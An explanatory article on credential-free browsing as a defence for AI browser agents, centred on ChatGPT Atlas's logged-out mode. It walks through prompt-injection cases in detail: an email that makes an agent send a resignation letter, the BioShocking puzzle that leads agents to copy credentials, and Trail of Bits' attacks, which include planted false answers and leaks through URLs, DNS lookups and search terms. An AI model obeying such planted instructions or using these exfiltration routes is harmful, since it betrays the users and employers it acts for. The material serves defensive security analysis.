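# Running AI browser agents without the user's logins to limit the damage of prompt injection

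## What a browser agent inherits from its user

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's request, such as finding a hotel or filling in a form. Its main security problem is prompt injection, in which the agent follows text placed in a page, email or other content as if the user had written it. Developers have made these attacks much harder, but some still succeed. Credential-free browsing limits the damage by running the agent in a browser that holds none of the user's cookies, open sessions or saved passwords, so an attacker who takes over the agent has less to steal or misuse. However, the agent can't do tasks that need an account, which include much of what people want an agent for.

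### How sign-in works

HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch pages, doesn't link one request to the next, so a website needs another way to connect requests with an account. When the user signs in, the browser sends a name and password, and the server checks them, often together with a code from the user's phone. If they match, the server opens a session (a record that this account is signed in) and returns a long random string that identifies it. The browser stores the string in a small file called a session cookie and attaches the cookie to every later request to that site. The server can then return the user's own inbox or bank balance without checking the password again.

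A session cookie works for whoever presents it, including an agent running in the user's browser. The agent doesn't need a phone code, because the user already passed that check at sign-in. Banks tend to end a session after a few idle minutes, but mail services and social networks commonly keep one open for weeks, so an ordinary browser holds many open sessions at once. Where a session has expired, the browser can often fill in a saved password and start another. An open mailbox can also give access to other accounts, since many sites send their password-reset links there.

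An agent in this browser needs no password and never has to see a cookie. When it opens the mail service's address, the browser attaches the cookie as usual and the inbox appears. The agent has the same access to every other site where the user has an open session, all at the same time. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser as working "inside your browser, just as you would". The browser's same-origin policy stops code from one site reading data belonging to another, but an agent can read one tab and type into the next, as a person can.

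### Why prompt injection persists

OpenAI gives an example from its own testing. Its engineers trained a language model to invent attacks on the Atlas agent. One of these was an email with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the test user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply.

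Browser agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because the user's words and a stranger's words reach the language model as one stream of text. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that these agents share. At each step, the agent sends the model the content of the current page along with the user's task, the model returns an instruction, such as a click on a button, and the agent carries it out. Database engineers had a similar problem with attackers typing commands into web forms. They largely solved it by sending commands and user data through separate channels, but language models have no such separation. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), calls their inability to distinguish data from instructions a fundamental limitation.

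An agent also cannot ignore every instruction on a page, because many are legitimate: enter the date in this format, press "Continue", see the new version of this form. Shapira and colleagues designed their attacks to look like these instructions. A planted comment would look like a system note and recommend another website "for a more complete analysis", rather than order the agent to drop its task. In 2025, they tested this technique on four agents with nine kinds of harmful action and reached success rates of 80 to 100 percent.

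OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Google calls the model that plans the agent's actions in its Chrome browser "inherently vulnerable" to injection, because it must read untrusted pages. Both companies put further defences around the model. Google, for example, uses a second model, which never sees the web content, to check each action.

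### Current success rates

Prompt injection succeeds much less often than it used to. Anthropic tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker, a program that adjusts its attacks as it goes, and allowed it 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 percent of the time with the company's improved safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, failed in all 129 test scenarios when the agents ran in Anthropic's own software.

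"Solved" is too strong a word for that result. Test scenarios are not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they were, zero in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent (the usual 95 percent bound is three divided by the number of trials). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety document published with that model in September, the company built its latest browser tests by generating attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and replaying them against newer ones. Some of these attacks still work when there are no additional safeguards. An attacker who tunes the text to the current model would presumably do better.

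The best source for comparing companies is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security firm that collects successful attacks in public competitions. It covers coding, tool use and controlling a computer through its screen, but not browser agents specifically. The usual measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic reports 1.0 percent for Fable 5.1 and 9.2 percent for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result in that comparison among other developers' models. Two days later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 8.5 percent for the new model and 27.0 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack sets and safeguards differ slightly, so the order of the models is more reliable than the gaps between them. Computer use is probably the most relevant part for a browser agent, and Fable 5.1's figure there is higher, at 4.1 percent.

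These scores also go out of date quickly. In July, Opus 5 scored 2.0 percent on the Gray Swan benchmark. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8 percent for the same model, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reports. Other details of the test had also changed, but the newer attacks are the most likely reason for the higher score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later that month, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

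Prompt injection is more likely to succeed when an attacker can keep trying. In February 2026 VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of a breach reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. In a comparable test of coding agents in Anthropic's September card, an attacker with 200 tries per scenario broke Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios, and in 18 of 40 when filters for injected text were running. Anthropic points out that this attacker had trained on the same scenarios, which few real attackers can do. But a real attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, and it works on any agent that opens it and follows the injected instructions.

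### Least privilege and the confused deputy

If some attacks will get through, the damage depends on how much a hijacked agent can do. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included least privilege among their design principles for protecting information in computers, which means that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors as much as from attacks. An agent that compares the prices of vacuum cleaners only needs to read public pages, but in the user's own browser it also has access to the user's mailbox, bank account and employer's documents.

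Norm Hardy described the same kind of failure in 1988 and called it "the confused deputy". His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for its debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records without any break-in. The compiler got its permission from one party and the file name from another, and it had no means of tracking which party each action was for.

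Like the compiler, a browser agent under prompt injection has access that the attacker lacks, such as access to the user's mailbox. Long before AI agents, a hostile page could exploit a browser in a similar way by making it send a request to another site with the user's cookie attached. Website developers learned to block such requests by checking that they came from the site's own pages. That check doesn't stop an agent, because the agent opens the site's own page and presses the button there.

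Hardy's preferred fix was to tie each permission to a specific request, so that the compiler could have written to the user's file only with the user's own authority. A similar fix may be possible for agents one day, but it depends on knowing whose instruction the agent is following with each click, which is what a language model gets wrong. Credential-free browsing is a cruder fix that leaves the agent open to confusion but gives it much less authority to misuse.

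### The three conditions and the Rule of Two

The programmer Simon Willison has turned these ideas into a short test for data theft, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". As Willison (2026) restates it in *OpenAI Help*, data can be stolen when a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data to an attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The last, called exfiltration, can be as simple as opening a web address that contains the stolen text.

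A browser agent running in the user's own profile meets all three of Willison's conditions by design: it has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. It can hardly avoid untrusted content, because it has to read the web. Removing the logins takes away most of the private data, though not what the user types into the request. Willison would start instead with the ability to send data out, which he thinks is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful. That is less obvious for a browser agent, because opening any page sends a request to a server, and the request can carry private data.

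Meta published a broader version of Willison's test in October 2025, the "Agents Rule of Two". Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should run under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Unlike Willison's test, the third property includes changing things, so Meta's rule also covers actions that steal nothing, such as sending a resignation letter, deleting a folder or buying the wrong product. An agent without logins keeps the first and third properties but mostly loses the second, which puts it within the rule.

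Both tests are yes-or-no, but real agents fall in between. An agent with access to one shopping account doesn't pose the same risk as one with access to a bank account.

### Expected loss

A simple formula handles such differences of degree better. Let *p* be the chance that an injection succeeds in a given period, and *H* the average harm when it does. Then:

expected loss = *p* × *H*

All the numbers in this example are invented. A user gives an agent 1,000 tasks a year, all on public pages. One task in 100 runs into planted text, and one in 100 of those encounters ends in a takeover. That makes 0.1 takeovers a year, or roughly a one in ten chance. If a takeover in the user's own browser costs $5,000 on average, the expected loss is $500 a year.

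Now the user removes the logins. The agent reads the same pages with the same model, so *p* stays at 0.1. The attacker can no longer reach the user's accounts, but can still feed the user false results or waste the agent's time. Suppose the average harm drops to $200. The expected loss is then $20. Keeping all the logins but using a model ten times as hard to hijack would have reduced it to $50, and combining the two measures would reduce it to $2.

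The $200 is the harm a successful injection can still do without the user's logins. This remaining harm is never quite zero in a credential-free design, and it is the number to look for when assessing one.

Removing logins reduces only *H*, with one small exception: an agent that cannot open the mailbox is not exposed to the injections in it, though it also cannot do the user's email. Reducing *H* has an advantage that the formula does not show. The value of *p* depends on the model and on attackers' ingenuity, and can jump when someone finds a new trick, but an account that the browser is not signed in to stays closed however persuasive the injected text is. The expected loss can also mislead because it is an average. Most takeovers might do no harm while one empties a savings account, so a user who could not absorb that loss has reason to cut *H* even where the expected loss looks small.

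### Four arrangements

How much an agent inherits depends on which browser it runs in and who has signed in there. Browsers keep cookies, saved passwords and settings together in a profile. Shapira and colleagues sort agents into four arrangements, based on whether they get the user's profile and whose computer they run on.

| Arrangement | Logins at the start | What else the agent can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
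| The user's own profile | All open sessions and saved passwords | Open tabs, permissions the user gave to sites, sometimes local files |
| A fresh local profile | None | Files on the user's computer |
| A cloud browser without logins | None | Nothing on the user's computer |
| A cloud browser the user has signed in to | The accounts the user signed in to there | Nothing on the user's computer |

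An agent can run in the user's own browser, with the user's cookies, or in a cloud browser, which runs on the provider's computer with its own cookies. Browser extensions usually work in the user's own browser. So did the agent in Atlas, which had access to the existing cookies unless the user chose its logged-out mode. Using the user's browser also allows attacks that don't involve passwords. In one, Shapira and colleagues had an agent join an online meeting with the camera and microphone on, using a permission the user had once given the meeting site.

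The second and third arrangements both run the agent without the user's logins, but they are not equally safe. A fresh profile protects the user's accounts but not the files on their computer, such as a tax return in the downloads folder. A cloud browser also keeps those files out of the agent's reach.

The fourth arrangement is easy to overlook because it looks like the third from the outside. Shapira and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's Operator, an early cloud agent. The user could sign in to a site during a task, and the browser could keep that login for later sessions. Accounts then accumulate one at a time, each for a good reason. A fresh local profile can also gain accounts this way if the user signs in halfway through a task. For the rest of that task, a successful injection can use the new account, but not the dozens of others in the user's everyday browser.

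## Logged-out mode in ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, for Mac on 21 October 2025. Paying subscribers could turn on agent mode, in which ChatGPT opened pages, clicked and typed in their browser. They could also run the agent in logged-out mode, without access to their logged-in accounts. Perplexity's rival browser, Comet, had no such option, according to TIME's *5 Things to Know Before Using an AI Browser*. OpenAI shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026.

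### What the mode removed

In logged-out mode, the agent "won't use any pre-existing cookies" and won't be logged in to any account "without your specific approval", according to OpenAI's help page *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. Zenity Labs' *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT’s Atlas Browser* reports that a logged-in agent could read and send the user's Gmail messages, but a logged-out agent that opened Gmail got the login page, and the user had to sign in before it could continue.

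Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tested seven AI browsers in January and February 2026 for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026). One test page said that a fictional Alice likes pigs if the visitor had a cookie, and that she likes cows otherwise. The Atlas agent saw the personalised version only in logged-in mode. The same was true of text the tester had typed into a form, including a password that the screen showed as dots. The logged-out agent apparently loaded a fresh copy of each page, which would not contain anything the user had typed.

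The agent could not use saved passwords in either mode. According to the launch entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes, it had no access to them or to the browser's autofill data, and it could not read files on the computer, download anything or install extensions. The choice of mode therefore mostly determined whether the agent could use the user's session cookies.

### What it left in place

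A logged-out agent could still fall for a prompt injection, because it could read any public page, follow links and fill in forms. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes at length a statement on these attacks that Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, published the day after the launch. One of his examples is an attacker who only wants to bias the agent's opinion while it shops. This attack doesn't require access to an account, so an agent asked which vacuum cleaner to buy may recommend the attacker's choice whether or not it is logged in.

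A logged-out agent could still send data out, and Zenity Labs points out that nobody can draw up a list of permitted destinations for a browser. The agent had less data to send when logged out, but it had access to the text of the user's request and may have had access to more.

Atlas had an optional feature called browser memories, which stored notes on what the user had been reading. OpenAI's examples include a trip to Big Sur the user is planning and two tea shops the user often visits. The company tried to filter out sensitive details such as bank account numbers, login details and medical records. Its help page on the agent lists browser memories among the things the agent could use, while its *ChatGPT Atlas* guide to data controls presents them as a separate setting from the login modes. Neither page states that logged-out mode turned the memories off, so a careful user would have turned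 them off separately.

Zenity Labs also tried an attack that doesn't depend on cookies, using ChatGPT's memory. Its researchers planted a memory during an ordinary ChatGPT session, confirmed that Atlas could see it, and triggered it there with a harmless question. According to the launch notes, the agent isn't allowed to read ChatGPT memories, so this test probably reached Atlas's chat feature rather than its agent.

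### The default

To start the agent, a user selected agent mode from a menu and described the task. Atlas then offered a choice between logged-in and logged-out modes. According to Zenity Labs, the user's first choice became the default for later tasks.

The agent was very probably logged out by default, at least by early 2026. The best evidence comes from Roesner and Kohlbrenner, who had to switch the agent into the logged-in state before it would use their cookies. They call this "a persistent setting", so the agent stayed logged in until the user switched it back. OpenAI's help page names no default, but it says that users "can also" use the agent in logged-out mode, which makes logged-in sound like the normal state. At launch, Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) reported only that users could choose.

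A logged-out default protects users who never change it, but those who switch to logged-in mode have to remember to switch back. Suppose a user switches to logged-in mode to order groceries and forgets to change it back. A week later, the user asks the agent to compare washing machines. The task needs only public pages, but the agent reads them with access to every account the user is logged in to.

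The access available to a logged-in agent also grew over time. When Atlas launched, users could import their passwords, bookmarks and history from another browser. In January 2026, OpenAI added the option to import cookies from Chrome, which could also carry over open sessions. Users who imported them no longer had to sign in to each site again, and a logged-in agent would have had access to those accounts from the start.

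### OpenAI's advice

Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for any task that doesn't require acting within the user's accounts. He thought logged-in mode was most appropriate for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". He wrote that asking the agent to add ingredients to a shopping cart is generally safer than a request like "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed".

The advice about scope is sound, but "trusted sites" is an unclear category. The risk of prompt injection depends on who can put text on the pages the agent will read, and users can't easily tell that from the name of the site. Even a trustworthy mail service delivers messages from strangers, and shops publish strangers' reviews.

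OpenAI had a further safeguard called Watch Mode, which was meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites such as banks if the user moved away from the tab. Willison tried it on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, and on an online bank. On both, Atlas carried on after he switched to another application.

In November 2025 Pranav Vishnu, the product lead for Atlas, gave TIME a simpler rule: start logged out and give the agent only as much access as the task requires. OpenAI repeated the advice in December and added the alternative of signing in only to specific sites during the task. This alternative comes closest to least privilege, since the agent starts with no access and gains it one site at a time. It is also the most trouble, because the user has to enter a password, and perhaps a code from a phone, each time the agent needs a new site. Logged-in mode takes one click, but it gives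 the agent access to every account the user is signed in to.

Meanwhile, OpenAI was making the agent better at jobs that need a login. The December advice warned against broad requests to deal with email. In February 2026, an update made the agent more persistent at tedious work, and the release notes gave the example of going through hundreds of emails to extract action items. That request is narrower than the one Stuckey warned about, but the agent still needs access to the mailbox, and any of the emails could contain an injection.

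### The resignation letter, logged out

OpenAI's December post also contained the attack in which a planted email made the agent resign on the user's behalf. OpenAI had trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. The model could send a draft injection to a simulator and get back a full record of what the Atlas agent would have done, including its reasoning. It then revised the draft and tried again, several times if necessary. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so the same attack would have been harder for them to develop. By the time OpenAI published the example, it had trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all users.

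The demonstration needed a logged-in agent because the agent read the user's mail and sent a message from the account. OpenAI did not publish a logged-out version of the demonstration, but the attack would have failed in that mode because the agent would have had no access to the account.

| Step | Logged in | Logged out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker sends the email | It arrives in the user's inbox | It arrives in the user's inbox |
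| The user asks for an out-of-office reply, and the agent opens the mail service | The inbox appears | The login page appears |
| The agent looks for what it needs | It reads the planted email and takes the text for an instruction | It finds no emails to read |
| The agent acts | It sends a resignation letter to the chief executive | It reports that it can't get in, or asks the user to sign in |
| The out-of-office reply | The agent never writes it | The agent can suggest a text, but the user has to set it up |

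The logged-out agent is safe here partly because the attacker put the injection in the inbox, which the agent can't open, so it never reads the malicious text. It also can't do most of the task, though it can still write a polite two-sentence reply saying the user is away until Monday, for the user to paste in.

If the user signs in to the mail service at this point, the attack works again from the third row on. Limiting the agent to one account doesn't help, because the mailbox is the only account the attacker needs. The remaining defenses are the model's own resistance to prompt injection and the confirmation that OpenAI's agents are supposed to request before sending an email. OpenAI advises users to check such requests carefully, but a user who is expecting an out-of-office message may well click "yes" without reading the request.

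The attacker could also put the same instructions on a public page, where a logged-out agent might read and follow them. When the agent opened the mail service to send the resignation, it would get the login page. At worst, it might send the letter from another address or through a public contact form. The attacker could have done that without an agent, so taking over the agent would gain them very little.

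### BioShocking

In June 2026 LayerX, a company that sells browser security, published an attack called BioShocking, after a video game whose main character is brainwashed into a false reality. It had worked on all six tools that LayerX tested: Atlas, Comet, three smaller AI browsers (Fellou, Genspark and Sigma) and Anthropic's extension for Chrome. The attack went like this:

1. The user opens a malicious page that contains a puzzle, and asks the agent to solve it.
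2. The puzzle rewards wrong answers. The agent answers that 2 + 2 is 4 and fails, then tries 5 and moves on. It concludes that normal rules don't apply in this game.
3. For the last step, the agent has to open an address ending in "/code" and copy the contents of a text box.
4. That address redirects the browser to a GitHub repository, a store of program code, that belongs to the user's employer. It contains credentials for logging in to a server.
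5. The agent copies the credentials, enters them as its answer and celebrates winning the game. The attacker now has them.

LayerX set up the file of plain-text credentials for the test, and eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* describes the repository as a mock. So no real secrets leaked, but the agents behaved as they would have with real credentials.

LayerX doesn't state which mode Atlas was in, but the attack makes sense only with a signed-in session. If anyone could open the repository, the attacker could read it without the agent. LayerX warns that in a real attack, the redirect could lead to any site where the user is signed in, and it advises users to revoke the agent's access when a task is done.

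A logged-out Atlas agent would have completed the first three steps in the same way, because the puzzle is on a public page and the false logic works on the model regardless of the browser's cookies. But when the agent is redirected to GitHub, its request doesn't include the user's session cookie, so GitHub returns a "not found" page instead of the private repository. The agent might submit the error message or invent an answer, but the attacker doesn't get the credentials.

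Unlike the resignation email, this injection reaches a logged-out agent and takes it over. After the redirect fails, the attacker still controls the agent and can use it for anything that doesn't require an account. For example, the attacker could make the text of the user's request the next answer in the puzzle, or tell the agent that the player has to sign in to GitHub to finish the level. In logged-out mode, the user would decide whether to sign in.

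*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the "all six" result in June 2026, but some of the findings were months old by then. LayerX sent its findings to OpenAI on 30 October 2025, nine days after the launch of Atlas, and lists the flaw there as fixed. It reported the flaw in Anthropic's extension in January 2026 and lists the patch as failed. LayerX gives no number of attempts, so its test shows that the attack could work but not how often. It also has a commercial interest in making AI browsers look unsafe, which is a reason to be careful with claims that go beyond the published test, such as that the method can get an agent to install malware.

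### Who should choose

Logged-out mode would have stopped both attacks, but only for users who had it on. Willison calls the mode "very smart" and has long similarly let coding agents drive a separate browser that has none of his sessions. But he objects to making users choose between logged-in and logged-out mode, a security decision he considers "an unfair burden to place on almost any user".

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for AI agents, makes much the same complaint. It approves of requiring users to turn on agent mode themselves, but it expects that many won't understand the risk of the logged-in option. Because Atlas remembered the choice, someone who picked that option once would probably run most later tasks logged in. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to older research that found people don't reliably notice browser warnings and get tired of permission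 requests. They recommend that people avoid AI browsers for now.

Some evidence suggests that people also misjudged what they were sharing with Atlas. *Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) quotes George Chalhoub of University College London, who said in launch week that importing every password from Chrome was so easy that users were "not really opting in knowingly". This is an expert's impression, not a survey, but it fits the research on warnings.

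OpenAI lets users choose whether to run the agent logged out, and its case for this starts with the tasks they want done. *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) argues that the browser is where a person's work, tools and context come together, and gives the examples of ordering ingredients for a dinner party and preparing a brief from a team's past documents. A logged-out agent can find the recipe, but it can't order from the user's usual shop or open the documents. In the same post, OpenAI admits that the safeguards won't stop every attack and asks users to "weigh the tradeoffs". Elsewhere, it lists logged-out mode among the controls that "keep you in control".

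The user knows whether a mailbox holds ten years of tax records or only newsletters, but OpenAI doesn't. Srini Devadas, a computer scientist at MIT, told Nolan that an assistant needs the user's data and privileges to be useful. He added that if attackers trick the assistant, "it is as if you were tricked".

But knowing what is in an account doesn't tell a user how likely an attack is, and OpenAI is much better placed to judge that. The person who chooses the setting may also not be the one harmed. In the BioShocking test, the credentials belonged to the user's employer. Yet a company couldn't set detailed rules for Atlas. OpenAI's guide for business customers lists no Atlas-specific policies, blocklists or allowlists "beyond the sign-in control", so an employee could put the company's code at risk with a setting that the company had no such policy to govern.

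The objection is strongest against the way Atlas saved the user's choice. Most people can tell whether a particular task needs an account. They know, for example, that they have to log in to order groceries but not to compare washing machines. It is harder to remember a month later which mode the agent is in. OpenAI could have returned the agent to logged-out mode after every task. Users would still have had the choice, and would have needed only one extra click to use their accounts.

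### The end of Atlas

OpenAI's release notes for Atlas from October 2025 to March 2026 list dozens of changes to tabs, imports and shortcuts, but mention logged-out mode only in the launch entry.

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Atlas. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) reports that OpenAI was cutting side projects and merging ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and Atlas into a single desktop app. The article does not suggest that security was a reason. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms that the browser no longer receives updates. The earlier shutdown notice, OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, told users where to find the agent next and listed "account login support" among the improvements there, but did not mention logged-out mode.

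## The Trail of Bits attacks with and without cookies

The resignation letter and the BioShocking theft each needed one of the user's accounts, but many attacks on browser agents don't. In January 2026 Trail of Bits published a study describing seven attacks on several AI browsers, from making the agent give a wrong answer to stealing the user's Instagram messages. The firm doesn't name the browsers, whose makers had declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it before publishing the details.

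The agents in these browsers reused the user's cookies automatically. Trail of Bits didn't repeat the attacks without cookies, but it explains each one in enough detail to work out which would still succeed. It gives no success rates, and the models it tested are at least ten months old, so current models would probably resist more of these attacks.

### Trust zones and violations

Trail of Bits divides the agent's surroundings into four trust zones that a secure browser should keep apart. The chat context holds the conversation and the agent's plans. Third-party servers run the language model, so anything that enters the chat usually leaves the user's computer. Each website the user visits is a separate zone, called a browsing origin, with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including the attacker's pages and documents.

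The agent's tools move data between these zones, and the study sorts the dangerous movements into four classes.

| Class | Movement of data | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat | The agent reads a page with planted instructions |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | From the user's websites into the chat | The agent opens the user's inbox |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | From the chat into the user's websites or browser | The agent signs the user in to a site |
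| CTX_OUT ("context out") | From the chat to the external network | The agent opens a web address that contains the user's name |

An attacker who achieves only INJECTION can plant false information in the chat. With CTX_OUT as well, the attacker can also read the chat, and adding CTX_IN lets them read the contents of the user's accounts. Together, these three classes match Willison's three conditions for data theft. REV_CTX_IN covers harm that doesn't require theft, such as a change to the user's browser.

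According to Trail of Bits, an isolated browser with no access to the user's cookies or history prevents CTX_IN and REV_CTX_IN. The firm doesn't claim this for INJECTION or CTX_OUT, since an isolated agent still reads strangers' pages and sends requests. The table applies these claims to the seven attacks. "Authors" marks a verdict that follows directly from the firm's claims about isolation, and "inference" marks one based on how the attack works.

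| Attack | Classes | Fresh local profile | Cloud browser | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False answers | INJECTION | Unchanged | Unchanged | Inference |
| Leaking the chat | INJECTION, CTX_OUT | Unchanged | Unchanged | Inference |
| Reading another site where the user is signed in | INJECTION, CTX_IN, CTX_OUT | Blocked | Blocked | Authors |
| Stealing Instagram messages | INJECTION, CTX_OUT | Blocked | Blocked | Inference |
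| Polluting the browsing history | INJECTION, REV_CTX_IN | Blocked | Blocked | Authors |
| Silent login to an attacker's account | INJECTION, REV_CTX_IN | Weakened | Weakened | Authors for the user's browser, inference for the agent's |
| Inferring location from search results | INJECTION, CTX_IN, CTX_OUT | Weakened | Blocked in most cases | Inference |

### False answers and leaked chats

To make the agent give false answers, the researchers planted text in a PDF and in a gist, a text file that anyone can publish on GitHub. An agent that read the text would claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, or recommend an invented company that had supposedly cut the cost of AI training a hundredfold. The researchers disguised the text as a corporate security policy requiring the agent to prefer the facts in it to outside sources. They also instructed the agent to answer any request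 for a summary by saying that the document described butterflies, so that a user who checked a suspicious file this way would not discover the planted text.

None of this involves a cookie. The harm depends on what the user does with the answer. It is very small for a question about the moon but could be large for a question about which company to hire.

In the chat leak, the planted instruction was to add the user's name to the end of an address on the attacker's server and open that address. The demonstration exposed only a name, but the method works for anything in the chat, including the user's request, which can itself be private. If a user asks for a clinic in Boston that treats a particular illness, a hijacked agent can send the illness and the city to the attacker even if the browser isn't signed in to anything. The chat may also contain attached files and data from pages the agent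 read earlier in the task.

### Why leaks need no login

A web server receives the full address of every page requested from it, even if the page doesn't exist. When the agent opens an address on the attacker's server that ends in the user's name, the attacker can read the name in the server's log. The server doesn't have to identify the sender.

Restricting the agent to a list of approved websites doesn't fully prevent data theft. Trail of Bits got around such lists with domain lookups. Before a browser can open a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The researchers had the agent open an invented subdomain of an approved site, such as one with the stolen data in front of "wikipedia.org". The subdomain doesn't exist, but the lookup still sends out the data.

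The attacker still has to see that question. This is possible if the lookup is unencrypted and the attacker can watch the traffic, for example on a shared Wi-Fi network. A cloud browser should make this harder, because its lookups start in the provider's data center and never cross the user's Wi-Fi.

The attacker can also get stolen data through search terms. The agent searches Google for the data together with very rare words that appear on the attacker's page. The attacker then uses Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners, to see which searches brought up the page, so the agent never has to open it.

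Web servers, the DNS and search engines all answer requests without a login, so removing the user's logins leaves these routes open. Closing them requires limiting the agent's outgoing requests, as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode does. Trail of Bits reports that the models' training "was not a real obstacle in practice", because an exploit can use ordinary functions such as opening a page.

### Reading the user's accounts

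The cross-site leak adds one step to the chat leak. The agent first opens another website where the user is signed in and reads the user's name in the greeting. It then leaks the name through a domain lookup. Trail of Bits considers this functionally identical to cross-site request forgery, an older attack in which a hostile page exploits the user's cookies.

An agent without the user's cookies gets the logged-out version of the page, which shows a sign-in button in place of the user's name. The injection still succeeds, and the agent may still send something to the attacker, but it doesn't have the user's name to include.

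The Instagram attack starts with a direct message containing planted instructions. When the user asks the agent to summarize their Instagram page or the last message they received, the agent reads the instructions and collects contacts' names or pieces of other messages. It can send these out through a web address or a side channel such as a domain lookup. If the agent has a tool for interacting with the page, it can also send them through Instagram's own chat, so the stolen data never leaves Instagram.

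Trail of Bits doesn't list CTX_IN for this attack, presumably because the user has asked the agent to read the messages. The firm's claims about classes therefore don't establish what happens without cookies, but it's fairly clear that a logged-out agent would get Instagram's login page and never see the planted message, just as it would never have seen the resignation email. It also couldn't write the summary, because it couldn't read the messages.

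The same attack can work on any website that displays other people's text. The study's examples include Reddit, GitHub and Wikipedia. Much of that text is public, so a logged-out agent can still read instructions planted in a comment, but it can't collect the user's private messages from the same site.

### Changing the user's browser

Many websites let people sign in with a "magic link", which arrives by email and signs in whoever opens it. An attacker can request a link for their own account and put it on a page along with instructions for the agent to open it. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the agent opens the link and signs the user's browser in to the attacker's account. The user may not notice and may upload a document or save a home address there, and the attacker can read it later. Magic links usually expire quickly and work only once, so the attacker would have to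 keep supplying new ones.

An isolated browser keeps the attacker's session cookie out of the user's everyday browser, which is what Trail of Bits means when it writes that isolation blocks changes to the user's context. But a browser in which the user can sign in has to accept cookies, so the magic link can still sign the agent in to the attacker's account. If the user then asks the agent to fill in a job application on that site, the agent may type the user's work history into that account. This can happen for as long as the browser keeps the cookie. Deleting cookies after each task limits the problem to that task, but in a cloud browser that remembers logins, it can continue in later tasks.

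History pollution doesn't require the agent to be logged in to any account. Some AI browsers add every page the agent visits to the user's history, or give the agent a tool for doing so. An attacker can use this to fill the history with illegal websites, which the user would find hard to explain to an employer or the police.

The agent may still visit the sites in an isolated browser, but that browser has its own history, so the visits don't appear in the user's. Visits from a fresh local profile go over the user's own internet connection, where they may appear in an employer's network logs, while visits from a cloud browser go over the provider's connection.

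### Location and the user's computer

In the location attack, the planted instructions have the agent search for the nearest restaurants, find the city that appears most often in the results, and open a web address containing that city's name. The attack works because search engines tailor these results to the person searching.

A search engine can estimate where someone is from a signed-in account, from past searches linked to a cookie, or from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. A fresh local profile removes the account and the past searches but keeps the user's IP address, which often reveals the city or region. Any server the agent contacts directly also receives the IP address, so the attacker doesn't need the search. Trail of Bits classes personalized search results as CTX_IN, which isolation should prevent, but that claim is probably too strong for a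 browser on the user's own computer.

A cloud browser searches from the provider's data center, so a search for nearby restaurants may return ones in another state. The attacker learns the user's city only if the provider passes on the user's location or the city is already in the chat. A request for "a table in Boston tonight" reveals the city in any browser.

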